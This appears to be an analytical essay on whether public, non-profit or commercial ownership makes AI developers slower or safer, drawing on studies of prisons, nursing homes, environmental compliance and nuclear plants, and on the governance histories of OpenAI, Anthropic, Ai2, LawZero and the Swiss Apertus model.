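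The evidence on prisons was thin. Private prisons were perhaps 10 per cent cheaper per prisoner, mostly because they paid guards less. An evaluation by the state of Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones and rated all three highly. But over 15 months, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the public prisons reported 21 and 51. It also reported 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6 at the public prisons. Differences in what the prisons reported may explain some of the gap. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico favoured the private one.

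Hart and colleagues' model assumes that officials act for the public. They note that a corrupt politician will tend to privatise too much, because a company will pay a large bribe for a valuable contract. A politician who wants to reward public-sector unions with jobs will privatise too little.

They also warn against confusing private ownership with competition, since public agencies can compete with one another and a private company can be a monopoly. Most comparisons of public and private owners don't separate the two, so they are hard to apply to AI, where a change of owner might leave the race unchanged.

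### Nursing homes

Nursing homes fit Hansmann's theory well. Residents are often too ill to complain, and their families see only part of what happens. Glaeser and Shleifer cite the economist Burton Weisbrod, who found that for-profit homes gave residents more sedatives, a cheap way to keep them calm.

The broadest comparison is a systematic review by Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*. The review covers 82 studies, with data from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured non-profit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in 3. The rest were mixed. In the pooled results, non-profit homes had about 11 per cent more or better-qualified staff, and the odds that a resident had pressure sores were about 9 per cent lower. Non-profit homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer faults found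 by inspectors, but chance could explain these two differences.

These studies compared existing homes, so part of the gap could come from differences in the patients each home attracts. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem in a study of US nursing homes bought by private-equity firms, which usually buy businesses with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Patients tend to pick a home near where they live, so the researchers used each patient's distance from the nearest private-equity home to separate the effect of ownership from differences between patients. They estimated that private-equity ownership raised the death rate of short-stay patients by 11 per cent. Staffing also fell. A simple comparison would have hidden much of the harm, because the private-equity homes took in healthier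 patients.

Many of the homes were already for-profit before the takeover, so the deaths are evidence about the effects of pursuing profit more strongly, and only indirect evidence about non-profits. This suggests that two AI companies with the same legal form could behave quite differently if one had more debt or more impatient investors.

### Public bodies that break the rules

Public ownership looks worse when a regulator can measure the harm. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared public and private organisations that do the same work under the same US environmental laws. They used records from 2000 to 2011 for over 3,000 power plants and over 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and from 2010 to 2013 for over 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act (Indiana University, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply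 with environmental regulations*, 2015).

| | Public compared with private organisations |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities: failing to monitor the water properly | 29% more likely |

According to a London School of Economics blog, public power plants and hospitals that broke the law were also 20 per cent less likely to be fined than private ones. The other gaps were much smaller, at 1 per cent for punitive sanctions of any kind and 3 per cent for formal action against water utilities.

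Konisky and Teodoro explain both results by the different pressures on public and private managers. A private firm can often pass the cost of obeying the law on to its customers. The manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes, which may be harder than installing the equipment needed to comply. A fine also hurts a public body less, because taxpayers bear it and no competitor is waiting to take its customers. Regulators know this, and also that a public body may have powerful allies. Konisky and Teodoro give the example of the US Navy, which the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put out of business.

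Their best example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government. It fought environmental laws that blocked its Tellico Dam and lost a series of administrative and court battles. It then obtained an exemption through legislation, which would have been much harder for a private company.

Some public bodies probably have a harder job. A town may run its own water system because no company wants to, and old pipes in a poor town would cause violations under any owner. A violation also may not injure anyone, especially if it is only a missed test. Even so, the results count against the view that a public body will look after the public without supervision.

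The contrast with nursing homes makes sense if for-profit companies respond to whatever somebody measures. They have a financial reason to avoid violations when they expect a fine for each one, and to give patients too little attention when they expect no penalty for it. Public and non-profit managers feel both pressures less.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

Nuclear plants need to be very safe, and their expensive equipment earns money only while it runs. For four decades, regulated utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States, and regulators set prices that gave the utilities a return on their investment almost regardless of how well the plants ran. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that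 the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at other reactors over the same period. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the plants also generated more electricity. Her shorter article, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concluded more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved. Her explanation is that managers who sell power at market prices have good reason to avoid safety incidents, because a reactor that has shut down has no power to sell.

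Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined research on unplanned emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures of reactor safety. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found that the sales had a much smaller effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only data from before 2008, they found no statistically significant effect. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that profit-seeking owners made the plants less safe, as critics had predicted they would.

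Most of the sellers were already shareholder-owned companies, so this isn't a test of public against private ownership. Their "public utility" status meant that they served the public at regulated prices. The change in pricing altered how much money a well-run plant could earn, and it came at the same time as the change of owner, so nobody can cleanly separate the two. Emergency shutdowns are also a measure of routine safety. A meltdown is so rare that a decade of data from about a hundred reactors can't show whether its probability has risen slightly.

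### Schedule pressure without shareholders

The US space agency, NASA, is a public body with no shareholders. It launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on a very cold morning in January 1986. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching because the rubber seals in the boosters might not work in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

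NASA had promised cheap and frequent shuttle flights. It flew 9 in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year. The presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger accident found that trying to keep up this schedule had put growing pressure on the agency. A public body can therefore rush for reasons such as its budget, its prestige and its promises to politicians.

But profit still played some part. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. A public AI developer would buy chips, computing power and probably much of its engineering from companies, so it too could be a customer in a hurry with suppliers reluctant to refuse it.

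### The race to read the human genome

The sequencing of the human genome is a rare case of a public project and a company attempting the same scientific task at the same time. Public agencies and charities paid for the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that planned to sequence the genome in about three years.

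| | Human Genome Project | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1990 | 1998 |
| Original target | 2005 | 2001 |
| Announcement of a rough draft | June 2000, jointly with Celera | June 2000, jointly with the public project |
| Publication of the draft | February 2001 | February 2001 |
| Finished version | April 2003 | None |

Within months of Venter's announcement, the leaders of the public project moved their final target up to 2003 and added an earlier goal, a rough draft, which they later moved up to 2000. Faster sequencing machines became available in the same years, so competition was not the only reason for the speedup. But they chose to publish an incomplete draft first largely in response to Celera.

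Celera and the public project finished their drafts of the human genome at about the same time. Celera took far less time, but it started eight years later with better machines, and it used the public project's freely available data to help assemble its draft. The public project then spent almost three more years closing gaps and correcting errors, work that Celera had little commercial reason to do.

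The public project released its data for anyone to use, while Celera sold access to its data and restricted what others could do with it. Some genes were in Celera's data first and stayed under its restrictions until the public project sequenced them again, which took up to two years. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that these restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent, and that the effect continued after the restrictions ended.

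Williams's estimate is relative to a world in which those genes had always been free to use. If Celera's challenge also made the public project finish sooner, everyone benefited, but the estimate doesn't subtract that benefit. A fair verdict on Celera would have to weigh both effects.

More follow-up research on genes was almost purely a benefit, which might not be true of research that builds on a dangerous AI system. If a public developer published its most capable models, as the genome project published its data, it would help scientists and small firms, but also anyone trying to overtake the developer or use the models for harm.

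### What carries over to AI

Some AI harms, such as leaks of personal data, resemble pollution in that a regulator can count them and fine the developer responsible. For these harms, the environmental evidence suggests that a well-regulated company might do as well as a public developer or better. The evidence also points to a difficulty in combining public ownership with strict outside supervision. A regulator couldn't credibly threaten to close a public developer that the armed forces depended on, just as it couldn't with the US Navy.

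The danger that a model will behave badly in an unforeseen situation is closer to the problem of the prison guards. Nobody can yet write a contract or safety standard that covers every such situation, so a company can take shortcuts without breaking any rule. Hart and colleagues leave out cuts that do more damage than they save, but a shortcut that risks a catastrophe would be one of these. If each dollar saved in the prison example caused two dollars of damage, the contractor would make the same cuts as before, and the total would be a loss of 288. The public manager would make none, because the government would refuse them all, and the total would be a gain of 7.

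That result depends on the government being able to recognise the damage even though it can't prove it in court. An official visiting a prison can see that the guards are inexperienced, but one visiting an AI developer may be unable to tell a harmless shortcut from a disastrous one, and the developer's own staff may not know either. Public ownership removes a reason to take shortcuts, but it doesn't help officials or staff identify the dangerous ones.

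The argument for non-profits applies less well to AI, because it mainly concerns protecting customers, donors and employees. Families pay more for a nursing home they trust. The victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be people who had never bought anything from the developer, so no one pays extra to protect them. A non-profit developer would protect them only if its managers cared about them or its donors insisted on it. Glaeser and Shleifer's point about very profitable firms is also a bad sign, since leading AI developers hope for far larger profits than any nursing home makes.

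In the model of Hart and colleagues, the weak incentives that stop a public manager from making harmful cuts also give her little reason to develop new ideas. Someone who wants AI capabilities to grow slowly may welcome that, but making AI safe also takes new ideas. A public developer would therefore have to reward safety research in some other way, perhaps by giving researchers prizes or judging managers on it.

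Most of the differences between owners in nursing homes and environmental compliance are about 10 to 30 per cent. Cutting everyday harms by that much would be well worthwhile. But people who argue for a slower developer usually assume a much larger reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, and averages over thousands of ordinary organisations can't show whether ownership has that effect on very rare disasters.

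One argument for public ownership gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful. Hart and colleagues argue that nobody seriously proposes to privatise the armed forces because a company that owned a country's nuclear weapons could hold the country to ransom. A general could try this too, but the government can dismiss him as soon as it suspects him. It would have to wait for a company to break its contract, and by then it might be too late. The same reasoning would apply to a superintelligence that gave its owner comparable power, provided that officials noticed the threat in time and were not planning to misuse the superintelligence themselves.

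## What happened when AI developers were set up to put the public before profit?

Over ten years OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, went from a pure non-profit to a public benefit corporation under a non-profit's control. Its rival Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation and later gave a group of outside trustees power over its board. Both promised to put the public first, so their records are evidence of how well developers keep such promises once they need billions of dollars.

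### OpenAI as a charity

In December 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion but gave about $130 million, according to OpenAI. In 2017 its leaders concluded that building artificial general intelligence would take billions of dollars a year, more than they expected donors to give. They and Musk discussed creating a for-profit company but disagreed over who would control it, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

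Two months later OpenAI published a charter. Its most unusual promise, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), was to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The typical trigger given in the charter was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

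Keeping that promise would take one competitor out of the race at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and a developer that wants to keep competing can always find fault with its rival. US antitrust law may also be an obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and Felstead argues that the risk of an investigation may deter developers from cooperating even on safety.

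### The investors arrive

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making subsidiary to raise money from investors and offer its staff a share of the profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could get back up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would receive anything beyond that. Until investors reached the cap, they had the same reason to want fast growth as investors in any other company. Microsoft put in $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

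The non-profit's board still controlled the subsidiary and could legally disregard investors altogether. OpenAI advised them to think of their money as something like a donation.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

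The evidence is mixed on whether this was a victory of profit over safety, as people often describe it. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Employees may simply have objected to a sudden decision that nobody explained to them.

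Whatever their motives, the directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no investor could outvote them. But they could not stop the people who knew how to train the models from leaving, and Microsoft owned the computers. Staff with shares lose money when a board slows the company down, and a competitor will usually hire them.

OpenAI's safety work also suffered. In July 2023 the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team to study how to control superintelligence. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, who later joined Anthropic, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

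### What the attorneys general kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, are responsible for protecting charitable assets. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the attorneys general obtained several further conditions:

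- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.
- The chair of that committee sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to be in the same position.
- OpenAI has to tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

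This arrangement is in some ways stronger than the one that failed in 2023, because public officials now have written commitments to enforce. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely be supervising themselves. The Foundation also has money at stake. If halting a model cut the company's value by a tenth, a $130 billion holding would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other good causes. And the power to stop a release would not have prevented the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

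Musk tried to enforce the original promise in court, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put his claim at $150 billion. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. The jurors had been instructed to go no further if they found this, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict two days later.

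The rest of the case was still going on in August 2026. Musk and his AI company, xAI, accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for instance by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing its rivals. The judge doubted these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for further argument. She also appointed a mediator to help the parties settle the whole dispute.

No court has ruled on how far a charity can go in turning itself into a business. Musk's record doesn't suggest that being a public benefit corporation offers much protection. He founded xAI with that status in 2023, but the company had given it up by May 2024, while his first lawsuit against OpenAI was under way.

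### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the founders thought this legal form was not enough. The law lets directors weigh the public interest, but the public can't hold them to it because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

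Anthropic therefore created a trust with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect directors but pays it no money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out the current division of power.

| Who | Main powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Elect and remove a majority of the directors | Do not manage the company or dismiss its chief executive themselves |
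| Directors | Choose and dismiss the chief executive | Most of them depend on the trustees for their seats |
| Seven co-founders | Cast 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the remaining directors | Cannot vote in the trust's elections of directors |
| Public shareholders | Have one vote per share | Together have at most 49.9% of the votes |
| Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Share in the profits | Have no vote, except where the law requires one |

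If the trustees wanted a new chief executive, they would have to replace enough directors to get a majority that agreed with them. That may be harder than the table suggests. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's rewrite of news reports, describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors, the other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. If that is right, the trustees can't get a majority without at least one person the founders accept. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee.

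Shareholders can also override the trustees. Anthropic called the trust an experiment when announcing it in 2023, and let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The trustees have changed as well. The first five included Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre devoted to making AI do what people intend. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity, remains. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the others as a national-security expert, the economist Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who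 aren't AI researchers can still dismiss a dishonest director, but they may need expert advice to recognise a dangerous model.

For now, Anthropic's restraint depends mainly on its founders. Any four of the seven can direct their joint vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't agree, the vote generally follows how other shareholders voted. Their special share expires some time after fewer than three of them remain in the group. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees could become more powerful as the founders leave.

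Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the public offering price, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of that stake. A founder who honours the pledge would keep only 20 cents of each extra dollar the stake is worth. This is a weaker version of the rule that stops a non-profit's manager from keeping its surplus. It reduces greed but not ambition, and a founder who wants to give more to charity still has a reason to want a higher share price.

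### The promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what those models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Because leads over rivals are usually short, the new condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing in most situations where a pause would matter. The company's reason for the condition is that if it stopped, a careless rival close behind might build the dangerous system first.

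But every developer in a close race can reason this way. In the models where firms restrain each other, each holds back as long as its rival does. A developer that promises to pause only when it is well ahead offers a close rival no such reward for slowing down. Seven months later, Dario Amodei made proposals for industry-wide pacing that come closer to the kind of bargain those models support.

Anthropic has given up revenue for other principles. In the same month it refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department moved to drop it as a supplier. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days, so the military still had a supplier.

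### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. According to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, it raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale to firms including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, was due to buy $10 billion of that. Investors wanted nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, although the founders would be able to outvote them on almost everything.

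Amodei promised that day to take as long as necessary to make each system safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic had also warned investors that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Because of that warning, shareholders who sue over a slow release will have trouble claiming they weren't told of the risk.

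But investors can create pressure without votes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while its cash before the listing was $131 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. At that rate, the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue. Anthropic can meet them only if sales keep growing quickly or investors keep funding it, and either could become harder if it fell far behind its competitors.

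newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of Anthropic's filing, reports the company's warning that competitive pressure, the departure of senior staff or rapid growth could draw it away from its mission. Mowshowitz believes Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic won't slow down alone. Its delay of at least six weeks to its next model is some evidence against that conclusion, but the delay is short compared with the years that some advocates of slower AI have in mind.

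### Developers that stayed non-profit

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, in 2014. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025, partly to work on AI safety away from commercial pressure.

| | Ai2 | LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Allen's fortune, plus $152 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia (announced in 2025) | About $30 million in donations at its launch |
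| Staff | In the low hundreds | About 15 at its launch |
| Models | Olmo, a family of language models with up to 32 billion adjustable numbers in the third version (2025) | A planned "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict instead of pursuing goals of its own |
| Openness | Publishes the models, their training data and the code | Started as a research project, with no model to publish |
| Distance from the frontier | Competes with other open models of similar size, well behind the leading companies | Does not aim to build the most capable model |

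Ai2, which develops Olmo, and LawZero have no investors, so neither has abandoned its mission to satisfy them. Both do things that companies have little reason to do. Olmo lets outside researchers trace an answer back to the text that may have produced it, while most commercial models let them study only the answers. LawZero hopes its system could check the plans of commercial AI agents and block harmful ones. This could reduce the danger from other developers' products if those developers agreed to use it.

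Anthropic's public offering raised about 2,700 times as much money as LawZero had at its launch. Ai2 has no shareholders, but it isn't independent of industry, since about half of its $152 million grant comes from Nvidia.

### From capital to speed

These histories suggest an explanation of how the need for capital can undo a non-profit's control:

1. Training frontier models takes more money than donors have been willing to give.
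2. Investors will supply it if they expect a return.
3. The developer needs products to provide that return.
4. Customers switch to better models within months, so the developer has to keep releasing new ones quickly.

OpenAI is good evidence for the first step. Its founders had wealthy friends, a famous cause and pledges of $1 billion, but they still turned to investors within four years.

The other steps are less certain. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors had put in about $3 billion, valuing it at $32 billion. So some investors will wait for a return, at least when the founder is a famous scientist. But $3 billion is less than 3 per cent of what Anthropic and its founders raised in November 2026, and even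 patient investors want a large return eventually.

A rich parent company can also remove the need for early products. Google bought the British developer DeepMind in 2014 and paid for years of research on games and protein structures. DeepMind's leaders spent much of that time seeking a more independent legal structure, partly because they didn't want a single company to control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. After the success of ChatGPT, it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put the combined group to work on competing products. DeepMind didn't have to find investors, but Google could change the laboratory's priorities in response to competition.

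Having a product to sell also doesn't always make a developer move faster. Anthropic had a version of its Claude chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it didn't want to speed up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic was much smaller then and had far lower expenses, so the same decision would cost it more today.

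### Would a rich non-profit have raced anyway?

OpenAI was already racing before it had any investors. In May 2015, months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affected society. The non-profit also competed for talent, paying Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. It announced GPT-2, then an unusually capable language model, a month before it created the profit-making subsidiary.

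More donations would therefore probably not have made OpenAI slow. With them, it might have avoided Microsoft's influence, the employees' shares and some of the pressure to sell products. But its founders cared who built AGI first, and in models of the race that concern makes developers hurry whether or not the prize is money. The public Human Genome Project also brought its deadlines forward when a company challenged it.

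Investors increased the scale of OpenAI's work. As a non-profit with $130 million in donations, it could want to win the race, but it could not pay for GPT-4. The success of ChatGPT then persuaded Google and others to spend far more on similar products. Without commercial money, OpenAI would probably have remained an ambitious laboratory whose rivals felt less need to hurry.

A non-profit would need an endowment far larger than any charity has to stay at the frontier today. Suppose it had to spend $80 billion a year on computing power, which is what Anthropic's commitments would come to if spread over ten years. An endowment that paid out 5 per cent a year would have to hold $1.6 trillion, roughly what Anthropic is worth. A non-profit willing to stay a year or two behind would need much less, because the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly.

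### Is it better to be at the frontier or to be pure?

Anthropic argues that commercial success helps its mission because some safety research requires frontier models, which only a successful company can afford to build. It also argues that a company that customers and competitors take seriously can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its precautions. Some evidence supports this. Within nine months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published their own frameworks for deciding when a model was too dangerous. On this view, an organisation that avoided commercial pressures but fell far behind the frontier would have little influence.

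One reply is that a careful company at the frontier also gives its rivals another competitor to fear. Suppose, as an invented example, that three companies are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and that each would have a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. A fourth company joins as an equal competitor, but takes enough care to halve its own risk to 20 per cent. If the others carry on as before, the overall risk falls to 35 per cent. If the extra competition raises the others' risk to 44 per cent, the overall risk is 38 per cent. If it raises their risk above about 47 per cent, the overall risk is higher than the original 40 per cent.

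A non-profit behind the frontier has no chance of building superintelligence first, so it can help only by making the companies ahead of it safer. In the same example, if its research lowered their risk from 40 to 38 per cent, it would do as much good as the careful company whose arrival had raised their risk to 44. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example suggests that a company's carefulness is a poor guide to how much good it does, because most of the danger comes from the other companies.

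The race to the top can also reverse. If rivals copied Anthropic's promise to pause, they may also copy its decision to make that promise conditional. Research at the frontier has a similar problem, because a technique that makes a model more reliable can also make it easier to sell, and so help pay for a more powerful one.

Anthropic's defenders can argue that the race would have gone on without it, since Google, OpenAI and several Chinese companies had their own reasons to continue. That is plausible for 2026, when one more competitor makes little difference, but less convincing for the early years, when a few dozen researchers and a few successful products could change how fast everyone else moved.

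The same reasoning has also justified one new competitor after another. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google with AGI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that took safety more seriously. Musk helped start OpenAI, lost faith in it and founded xAI. Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Each may have been right that they would be more careful than the last, but they also gave existing developers another rival.

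## What have governments built, and would a public developer be slower or safer?

A public developer doesn't have to repay investors, but it still answers to somebody and may have its own reasons to hurry. Governments can choose from three main designs. A public option gives people an alternative to commercial models. A state frontier project tries to build the most capable AI under one government's direction. An international laboratory belongs to several countries, and supporters often call it a "CERN for AI" after the European particle-physics laboratory.

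| | Public option | State frontier project | International laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, often through universities and a public supercomputer | One national government | The member governments |
| Who controls it | Researchers, at some distance from ministers | The head of government, perhaps with a board that the legislature sets up | A council of member states, or two powers jointly |
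| What it publishes | Nearly everything, including the model | Very little | Either everything, as CERN does, or models for the members alone |
| Effect on the frontier | Runs behind it without slowing it | Speeds it up, unless the government stops rival projects and then chooses to go slowly | Slows it only if the members also hold back everyone else |

### Apertus, the Swiss public model

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released the first version in September 2025. They have published almost everything about it, so anyone can examine it in detail. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe two models, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and one with 70 billion. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811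 languages. About 40 per cent of the text was not in English.

Training the larger Apertus model took about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost $15 million. The team's detailed estimate of the computation used is 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 6.3 × 10²⁴ given by a common approximation (six times the parameters times the tokens). The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about three times as much computation for GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier.

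The Swiss team excluded from its training data any website whose owner had asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away, even when an older copy of the site predated the request. The team also tried to stop the models from repeating their training text word for word. Models are usually trained to predict every token, but the team skipped some, chosen by a rule based on the 50 tokens before each one, so that a repeated passage had the same gaps every time.

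To test this, they planted passages from old books in the training data, some 128 times. The models generally repeated these passages no better than passages they had never seen. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 were exceptions, all from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. These texts appear all over the web in slightly different layouts. A different line break moves the gaps, so a model can learn from one copy the words hidden in another.

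A company could use the same method, but its customers would rarely notice if it didn't. Outsiders can and do check fully open models. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) evaluated the published summary of the training data and gave it full marks for completeness but only 48 out of 100 for the clarity of its general information.

### How far behind is it?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the first version with other models that anyone can download. The figures below are percentages, and higher is better in every column except the last, where lower is better.

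| Model | Developer | General knowledge | School maths | Advanced science | Local knowledge, 44 languages | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 69.6 | 77.6 | 30.6 | 58.2 | 31.9 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | European consortium with EU funding | 65.3 | 75.5 | 29.0 | 53.7 | 8.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2, a non-profit | 77.9 | 88.2 | 35.0 | 52.9 | 22.5 |
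| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 87.5 | 94.8 | 59.6 | 71.9 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 86.6 | 88.6 | 46.9 | 70.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 83.6 | 90.4 | 45.1 | 67.9 | 49.4 |

Each question in the advanced science test has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and Apertus did only slightly better. The best commercial models aren't in the table because their developers don't let people download them. OpenAI reported a score of about 86 per cent for GPT-5, released a month before Apertus, on a more strictly selected subset of the same questions.

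On a test of general knowledge, the Swiss model Apertus scored about the same as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI reported 70 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two developers asked the questions in slightly different ways. It suggests that Apertus was nearly three years behind the frontier on that test, although it was better than GPT-3.5 at school maths.

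A shortage of money is only part of the explanation. OLMo 2 beat Apertus on the three English tests with less than half as many parameters and roughly a fifth of the computing. Apertus did better than OLMo 2 on local knowledge in many languages, which is closer to what its builders wanted. Apertus's builders also hadn't yet used reinforcement learning, as most of the other developers had. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems with answers a computer can check, which particularly helps with maths and programming.

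The last column contains no evidence that public developers make safer models. The two publicly funded models complied with 8 and 32 per cent of the harmful requests, and the three commercial ones complied with 11 to 49 per cent. The Swiss team chose not to train Apertus to resist people who try to trick it. Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards with a little more training, so they thought organisations using it should add their own filters. They also checked by hand whether it would help with weapons or disinformation, and found nothing they thought should delay the release.

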